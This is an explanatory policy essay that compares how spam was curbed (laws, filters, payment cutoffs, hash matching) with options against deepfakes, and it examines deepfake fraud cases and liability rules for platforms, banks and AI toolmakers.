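Most spammers did not comply with the CAN-SPAM Act. *CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) analysed 2,071,965 messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to addresses that existed only to attract spam. It found that the Act had no observable effect on the volume of spam. Compliance with two of the three duties tested did not change, and compliance with the third fell. Kigerl's software counted any message containing a word such as "unsubscribe" as offering an opt-out, so true compliance may have been lower. According to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*, data from the filtering company MX Logic showed that the share of spam meeting the Act's requirements never exceeded 7%, and stayed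 below 1% throughout 2006.

Arrests may have had more effect. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, analysed 5.5 million messages from a 15-year period and found that detaining spammers deterred spam but fining them did not. He suggests that many spammers earned enough to pay the fines. Detention may also have reduced spam partly because spammers in custody cannot send much email. Either way, raising the maximum fine for deepfakes is unlikely to help much if offenders do not expect to be caught.

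### How filters recognise spam

Email companies defend against spam in two stages. They first refuse connections from computers known to send spam, which stopped more than 80% of incoming traffic at some companies in 2005, according to the FTC. Filters then score the remaining messages, partly by their words. If "refinance" appears in 20% of the messages that customers report as spam and 1% of other mail, its presence has a likelihood ratio of 20. A second word with the same ratio would raise that to 400, if the two words occur independently.

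Even imperfect filters can hurt a spammer's business. Kigerl cites one operation that made one sale for every 12.5 million messages. At that rate, a billion messages bring 80 sales. If better filters halve the number of messages that get through, the spammer makes 40 sales, or has to send twice as many messages to make 80.

*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested 11 spam filters in May 2026 on 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones, not counting newsletters. Nine caught more than 99% of the spam without flagging any legitimate messages. The free filter Rspamd caught 68% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. About half the companies chose to keep their results private, so the published scores may overstate the industry's performance. A filter with no false alarms on 1,177 messages could also have a true false-positive rate of about 0.25%. Even so, the nine filters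 did far better than the deepfake video detector that caught 24% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%.

An email filter can check the sender as well as the content. The owner of an internet domain can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and add a digital signature to each message. Google made this authentication compulsory for bulk senders to Gmail in 2024. The number of unauthenticated messages to Gmail users then fell by 65%, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services, and the figure measures compliance rather than spam. Microsoft began rejecting bulk mail that broke its rules in May 2025, and Gmail increased its rejections that November, according to Warmy, another email-services company.

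Email authentication is a disclosure rule that senders follow because mail without it may not arrive, whereas spammers lost nothing by leaving out the "ADV:" label. Bulk senders are mostly organisations with technical staff who can set authentication up. If a social platform rejected images without provenance metadata in the same way, it would for now mainly reject authentic pictures, because most genuine photographs come from people whose phones and apps don't attach that metadata.

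Authentication also doesn't show that a sender is honest. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing message that passed the signature check because the attacker had sent it through Jira, a genuine workplace service. Similarly, a photograph of a staged scene can have a valid provenance record.

### Cutting off the money

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the link in the message to the delivery of the goods. They bought medicines, replicas and software to see which banks handled the payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the products advertised by spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Spammers could replace a blocked website quickly, but changing banks was expensive, and few did it.

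The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. Discover noted the concern for civil liberties, which is reasonable because a card company could ruin a lawful business without a hearing. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed sellers' accounts, which especially hurt sellers of counterfeit software. Some sellers found new banks or tried to screen out test buyers, so the brand owners had to keep making test purchases and complaints.

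Nudification services also depend on other companies. In July 2025 the publication *Indicator* examined 85 nudification websites. Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of them, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. A month earlier, Meta had sued the company behind the CrushAI apps, accusing it of repeatedly evading Meta's advertising checks. In August, 47 US attorneys general urged payment companies to do more against sexual deepfakes. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, reported dozens of nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies removed some of them.

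These dependencies give regulators several places to apply pressure, but there is no evidence yet that three banks, or any similarly small group, handle most of the payments. The trade in child abuse images shows how much can get past payment companies even when the content is plainly illegal. The Independent's *Websites trafficking child abuse images see sharp increase in a year* (2026) reports that the number of websites selling such images doubled to 15,031 in 2025. Its figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds these images and gets them removed. The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the sites take credit cards as well as cryptocurrency and money transfers. The IWF wants a law requiring financial firms to detect and report payment links connected with the images.

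Cutting off card payments would probably deter casual users of nudification apps, many of whom would not buy cryptocurrency to make one picture. It would not affect free tools or open-weight models.

### Matching known images

Hash matching checks whether an image is on a list, not whether it looks synthetic. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, an assessor views every picture or video before the software makes a hash of each criminal one. Companies compare uploads with these hashes, so they never have to store or pass on the images themselves. Analysts at the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) review an item at least three times before listing it, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

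StopNCII, a service for adults run by the UK charity SWGfL, lets the person in the picture create the hash on their own device, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. StopNCII then shares the hash with participating platforms. The table's StopNCII figure comes from UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

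| System | What it covers | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| IWF hash list | Child abuse images and videos | 3.2 million hashes and 54 subscribing members in 2025 |
| NCMEC hash list | Child abuse images and videos | 12.1 million hashes, shared with 78 companies, at the end of 2025 |
| NCMEC's Take It Down | Sexual images of people taken before they were 18 | Over 273,000 images and videos submitted in 2025 |
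| StopNCII | Intimate images of adults | 2 million images and over 785,000 cases by November 2025 |

An ordinary hash changes with any alteration, so matching systems also use "perceptual" hashes, which change little when the picture still looks similar. PDQ, a method that Meta published, shrinks a picture and reduces its broad pattern of light and dark to 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places on average, and systems commonly treat 31 or fewer differences as a match. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes few of the digits, but mirroring or heavily cropping it can change so many that the system misses the copy. StopNCII has used PDQ for photographs but an exact hash for videos, so re-encoding a video would prevent a match.

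False matches are very rare. When Apple tested a perceptual hash in 2021, it reported three false matches in 100 million images. Rates this low matter because companies check so many files. Customers of Thorn, a charity that makes detection software, processed 415.3 billion files in 2025 and found 5.3 million suspected abuse files, according to Thorn's *2025 Impact*. Across that many files, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 415 million false alarms, while Apple's rate would produce about 12,500. But Apple's test did not include deliberate attacks, and within weeks of its announcement researchers had made different pictures with the same hash.

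A correct match can still lead to a wrongful removal if the image should not have been on the list. StopNCII never receives the pictures, so it cannot check them, and somebody could submit a hash of an embarrassing but lawful photograph of a politician. Platforms need to look at a matched picture before removing it, at least the first time.

The main weakness of hash matching is that it can't recognise a new image. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, 13.9 million were unique, so more than half were repeats. That share probably overstates how much circulating material is already known, because companies find known images more easily.

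Generative AI makes this weakness worse. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. British children made 420 reports of suspected faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. After a platform blocks one fake nude, its maker can use the same photograph to generate another with a different hash. A victim also needs a copy of the image to create a hash, so she cannot create one if she does not know the image exists.

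### Would detection work as well for deepfakes?

Email filters and hash lists rely on existing information, such as a sender's record or a known image. Once a victim has reported a sexual deepfake, platforms can use matching to stop many of its copies. They could also match an election deepfake that fact-checkers have exposed, but they would have to exempt news reports that show the clip to debunk it. When a new account posts a new deepfake, platforms have neither a known image nor a sender's record, so they must rely on detectors, which are much less accurate. Matching cannot catch a cloned voice on a telephone call because there is no upload to check.

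Email companies also had good reasons to update their filters, since they pay to receive and store spam and may lose customers who see too much of it. Customers supply fresh examples whenever they report a message. The updating cannot stop for long. In one experiment, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts and used them to train software to recognise others made in the same way. Just after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when the researchers received them. Two weeks later, 50% were.

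A social platform loses much less when it misses a deepfake than an email provider does when it misses spam, since most of the harm falls on the person shown or on the voters it misleads. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms can be penalised for leaving sexual deepfakes up, but only after a valid request. Users are also less help to platforms in finding deepfakes. Most people can recognise spam, but they are barely better than chance at recognising fake faces, so their reports would be unreliable training data for a deepfake detector.

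Mistakes by an email filter are usually easy to correct, because the recipient can move the message out of the junk folder, but political groups have long complained that filters treat them unfairly. In September 2026 Gmail opened a programme for verified US political committees, though their mail still goes to spam if the recipient reports it, according to Unspam's *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026). Wrongly deleting a genuine video of a candidate two days before an election is much harder to correct. Mistakes about reported sexual images are easier to correct, because a platform can hide an image during a review and restore it if the complaint was mistaken.

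Filtering also works against spam because spammers need to send so many messages. Someone who sends a billion messages to make 80 sales would lose most of those sales if filters blocked 99% of the messages. A deepfake can do harm without that volume, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate may need only one picture to get through.

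## Fraud with cloned voices and faces, and the case for liability rules

A fraudster with a cloned voice may also need to succeed only once, and prohibition, disclosure and detection are weak obstacles. Fraud was a crime long before deepfakes, so banning the fake adds little, and the fraudster will not label it. A grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson asking for bail money has seconds to decide and no detector to check the call. Several governments have therefore put duties on the companies whose services fraudsters use, such as platforms, telephone networks and banks, and some make those companies pay when they fail to meet them.

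### How one victim lost $900,000

In the summer of 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which Prime Minister Mark Carney seemed to recommend a cryptocurrency platform. According to CTV News, the advertisement was for a C$350 investment supposedly backed by the Bank of Canada. After she paid, someone called to say her money had tripled. Over the next few months she invested everything she had, including C$300,000 from a mortgage on her home, while a fake account showed her savings almost doubling. The calls stopped after her last payment, by which time she had lost about C$900,000.

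CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026) reports that Deborah Friesen, also from Ontario, lost C$83,000 after seeing a similar video. She lost the first C$13,000 because of the fake Carney, and the other C$70,000 to a man who called every day for months and chatted for an hour at a time.

Skene lost only C$350 directly to the deepfake, less than 0.1% of her total loss. The deepfake probably also made the later calls more believable, so it contributed to more of the loss than that. But the rest of the scheme was conventional fraud, and several companies had a chance to intervene.

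| Company | What it handled | What it could have done | Why that might have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | The fake video | Refused to imitate a prime minister | The maker may have used an open-weight model |
| Facebook | The advertisement | Checked who the advertiser was and whether it could lawfully sell investments | Fraudsters can open new accounts |
| Telephone company | The calls | Blocked or flagged a false number | The number may have been genuine |
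| Bank or mortgage lender | The loan and the payments | Asked what the money was for and delayed it | Skene believed in the investment and might have insisted |

CTV News names neither the tool nor the bank, so these are opportunities and not proven failures.

Facebook probably had the best opportunity to stop the scam, because it sold the advertisement and could have examined it before any victim saw it. During Canada's 2025 election campaign, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams*, found more than 40 Facebook pages sharing AI-generated advertisements that posed as news. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025), which published the study, counted seven deepfake videos of Carney in the advertisements. Meta had banned news from its Canadian services, so an advertisement that looked like a CBC broadcast should have stood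 out even without a deepfake detector.

Meta also earned money from such advertisements. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the company's internal documents attributed about 10% of its projected 2024 revenue to advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive. The documents also indicated that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more, so an advertiser rated 90% likely to be a fraudster could keep advertising.

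Platforms can do more to stop deepfake scam advertisements. Google received 90% fewer reports of them after it changed its policies on celebrity impersonation, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The figure is Google's own, and it leaves out deepfakes that people did not report because they believed them.

### How much money deepfakes account for

Official figures show that fraud is very costly, but they don't separate out losses from deepfakes. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Prevention Month 2026* (2026) puts reported losses at C$704 million for 2025, half of them from investment fraud. The centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026) puts them at C$351 million for the first half of 2026, and estimates that people report only 5% to 10% of frauds.

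The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. The table compares these losses with the totals that IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, published for each type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
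| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 4% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

In business email compromise, the criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment.

The 4% could be too low or too high an estimate of deepfake fraud. A victim who never realised the video of Carney was fake would not mention AI. But the count also includes emails written by chatbots, and some victims may have mentioned AI because a fake trading platform was advertised as using it. Emergency calls from supposed relatives, the best-known use of voice cloning, accounted for only about $5 million.

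Higher estimates often come from companies that sell protection. Romero-Moreno's 2026 law article, *The enforced technical mandate*, puts the average loss from criminal deepfake fraud above $500,000, but the figure comes from a company's blog. An average of publicised cases will also be too high, because small losses seldom make the news. In the article's best-known example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video conference with deepfakes.

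### US rules on calls and impersonation

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Both cases were based on false caller identification, so the FCC did not have to rely on the cloned voice. The action against Lingo is the more useful precedent for fraud, because regulators can find a company that puts a foreign swindler's calls on the US network, and that company has a licence to protect.

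US carriers must now digitally sign many calls to confirm that the caller may use the number displayed. As with email authentication, a valid signature does not mean that the caller is honest. One of the people who defrauded Friesen used WhatsApp, which the system does not cover.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* took effect in April 2024. It prohibits posing as a government body, a business or an official of either, and makes it easier for the agency to recover victims' money and seek penalties. It does not cover impersonation of private individuals, such as a caller posing as the victim's grandson.

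When the FTC announced the rule, it proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals and to companies that supply the means. A supplier would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use its product for impersonation. Suppliers could include AI companies and payment processors, according to *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the extension.

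In September 2026 the FTC asked the public whether it should update its impersonation rule to address platforms' role in impersonation scams (FTC, 2026). The agency is interested in the software that decides which users see an ad. Someone who clicks on one fake investment offer may be shown more of them, because the software uses clicks to choose which ads to show. The agency argues that platforms can "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", as quoted in Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*. It did not propose specific changes (*FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role*, 2026), so a binding rule is probably years away.

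Section 230 may also stand in the way, since an agency, unlike Congress, cannot make exceptions to it. The FTC's best answer is that a platform that chooses who sees a paid advertisement is responsible for that choice, not just for the advertiser's words. Platforms will reply that choosing an audience is part of publishing.

### When banks have to pay

A US bank must generally refund a transfer that a thief made without the customer's permission, but not one that the customer was tricked into making. Most scams involve the second kind of transfer. In Singapore, victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

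The UK has made banks refund these transfers since October 2024. The victim's bank must normally repay the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received it bears half the cost. A bank can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Splitting the cost puts some of the loss on the bank that let a fraudster open or take over an account, which previously bore little of it.

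The UK scheme covers only payments between UK accounts. It excludes money that a victim sends abroad or moves to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange before passing it on. Even if all of Skene's payments had qualified as one claim, the limit would have capped her reimbursement at about a sixth of her loss. A similar scheme would leave a wide gap in the United States too, where complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion lost in 2025.

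The scheme has compensated many people. Banks returned nearly nine-tenths of the eligible money in its first months, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Whether the scheme has prevented fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported 8% fewer cases of this kind in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but 12% higher losses. Refunds could make customers less careful, although few people would risk their savings on the chance of a refund. Having to refund customers also gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, and UK law now lets a bank hold one for up to three extra days while it investigates.

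Other governments spread the responsibility more widely:

- **Singapore** makes banks, and then telephone companies, cover losses from certain phishing scams if they neglected specified duties. This excludes payments that victims approved themselves. Separate rules let the authorities order platforms to act against scams.
- **Australia** passed a law in 2025 that allows penalties of more than A$50 million for banks, telephone companies and platforms that fail to take reasonable steps against scams. The duties apply only to industries that the government designates.
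- **EU** negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. A platform would have to reimburse the bank if it had been told about the fraudulent content and left it up. A transition period comes first.

Singapore has the most encouraging results. Scam losses fell by 17.9% in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, and by the same percentage year on year in the first half of 2026. Losses to scammers posing as government officials fell by 31.7%. Police had issued directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation, but they had also shut down 47,500 mobile lines, investigated more than 2,900 suspects and run public campaigns.

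The figures offer little evidence that the platform rules caused the improvement. Scam cases on the services Singapore had designated for special duties fell by 14.1%, while all scam cases fell by 14.4%. Stricter codes for platforms came only in August 2026, and the government has proposed raising the maximum penalty to S$10 million. Losses to investment scams, where fake endorsements are common, fell by just 5.1%. In Australia, reported losses had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, before its law passed, which is another reason not to give a new law too much credit.

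### Should toolmakers be liable?

Some campaigners want liability to start earlier. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), written for the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the law should concentrate on the companies that build powerful generators, because there are only a few of them, while billions of people can use the generators. Miotti and Wasil would make three groups liable for negligence: developers who train models, services that offer them to users, and cloud companies that rent out the computers. Developers would have to show that users could not easily get round their safeguards. The other two groups would have to watch for customers making deepfakes and cut them off, much as banks must look for money laundering.

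EPIC made a similar argument to the FTC about those who supply the means of impersonation, noting that they often act as gatekeepers. Some toolmakers neglect obvious precautions. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to have their voice cloned.

A court deciding whether a company was negligent can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947. With one addition, *q*, it shows when a toolmaker should have acted:

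B < *q* × P × L

A precaution is worth its cost if B < *q*PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of a fraud without it, L the loss from a fraud, and *q* the share of frauds that the precaution prevents. Suppose that asking each speaker to read out a random sentence costs $2 per cloned voice, that one voice in 2,000 is used for fraud, and that the average loss is $10,000. The expected loss is then $5 per voice, so the check is worth its cost if it prevents more than 40% of the frauds. It is not worth its cost if fraudsters still commit more than 60% of the frauds by switching to a tool without the check.

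This makes open-weight models a serious objection. Romero-Moreno points out that OpenAI's video app Sora closed in March 2026 while free software with similar abilities remained available. A careful criminal gang will use such software, but casual offenders may not bother, as with nudification. So *q* is probably higher for small family frauds than for thefts as large as the one from Arup.

Precautions also burden lawful users. A patient who has lost her voice to illness and wants to recreate it from old recordings cannot read a new sentence aloud. A satirist imitating a politician will not have the politician's consent. A cloud company could find deepfake makers only by inspecting what its customers run, including confidential work.

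How far companies restrict lawful users depends on the standard of liability. If companies had to pay for every fraud committed with their tools, the voice service in the example would face $5 of expected liability per customer. If it earned only $3 from each, it would have to raise its price, turn away anyone it could not vouch for, or close. Under a negligence rule, it could protect itself by running the $2 check, and might offer the patient another route.

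Liability also depends on what counts as knowledge. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, urged the FTC to consider the difference between actual and constructive knowledge. A company has actual knowledge if police tell it that an account is cloning victims' relatives. It has constructive knowledge if the account has cloned 300 strangers in a day and any sensible company would have noticed. A company can more easily avoid actual knowledge, because it can choose not to look. A constructive knowledge standard encourages monitoring, but ArentFox Schiff warned that companies could not easily predict what the FTC would think they had reason to know. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore also asked for guidance that companies acting in good faith could follow.

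Szóka and Jung (2024), of the think tank TechFreedom, objected that the FTC's proposal would cut short an unresolved debate about whether Section 230 protects AI companies. A voice-cloning company has a weaker claim to that protection than a platform that hosts a recording, because its software creates the recording, but the user still supplies the script.

### Checking the request instead of the recording

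A company can stop a deepfake fraud without recognising the fake. If Arup's employee had ended the video conference and rung a senior colleague on a number from the staff directory, the quality of the fake would not have mattered. In 2024 a caller imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive hung up when another executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

Calling back protects people only if they look up the number themselves, as the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre advises, because a fraudster's email will contain the fraudster's number. Another video call is not an independent check either. Romero-Moreno describes "injection" attacks, in which software bypasses the camera and feeds synthetic video into a bank's identity check.

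Calling back is cheap compared with the losses. In the first half of 2026, Singapore recorded 262 cases of business email compromise, which cost victims S$57.3 million, or about S$219,000 per case. A firm that checks 500 payment requests a year at S$10 each spends S$5,000, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one average loss every 43 years. A few huge cases raise that average, but even if the loss prevented were a tenth of it, one every four years would be enough. These losses nearly tripled while Singapore's total scam losses fell, so many firms evidently have room to improve.

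Banks can build checks into their own systems. Singapore's major retail banks now send an app notification when they call a customer, so a call without one is suspect. UK banks began checking in 2020 whether the name a customer enters matches the account, and euro-area banks have had to offer the same check since October 2025. A name check works well against a fake invoice in a real supplier's name. It would probably not have protected Skene, who expected to pay an unfamiliar investment company.

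Victims like her need someone to challenge the story, and the FBI has some evidence that this works. In 2025 its agents contacted 3,780 people who seemed to be falling for cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom had not known they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 per person. It also helped banks freeze 58% of the $1.16 billion involved in the thefts it tried to interrupt. The savings estimate depends on guesses about how much more each victim would have paid, and neither programme had a control group.

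There seems to be no controlled trial of call-backs against deepfakes, so the case for them rests on how they work. A call to the finance director's own telephone number reaches the director rather than the fraudster, even if the imitation was perfect.

### What liability changes

For platforms and toolmakers, liability mostly determines who must use the existing instruments. A platform that has to repay victims of fake advertisements will probably run detectors, read markings and ban some advertisers. A toolmaker liable for cloned voices will block certain requests, which amounts to a partial ban on the tool. Liability doesn't fix the instruments' weaknesses, but it makes companies lose money if they choose badly among them.

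Banks can delay a payment, check the payee's name or call the customer without deciding whether a recording is fake, and their refunds help victims when every safeguard has failed. Regulators therefore have options for dealing with fraud beyond detection, disclosure and prohibition.

If banks alone had to pay, however, Facebook would keep the money it earned from the fake Carney advertisement and have little reason to turn away the next one. The EU's plan to let banks recover refunds from platforms partly corrects this, but it applies only after someone has reported the content. A fraudster can replace a reported advertisement within hours. A duty to verify financial advertisers before they can buy space would stop more fraudulent advertisements, and it would apply equally to those made without AI.
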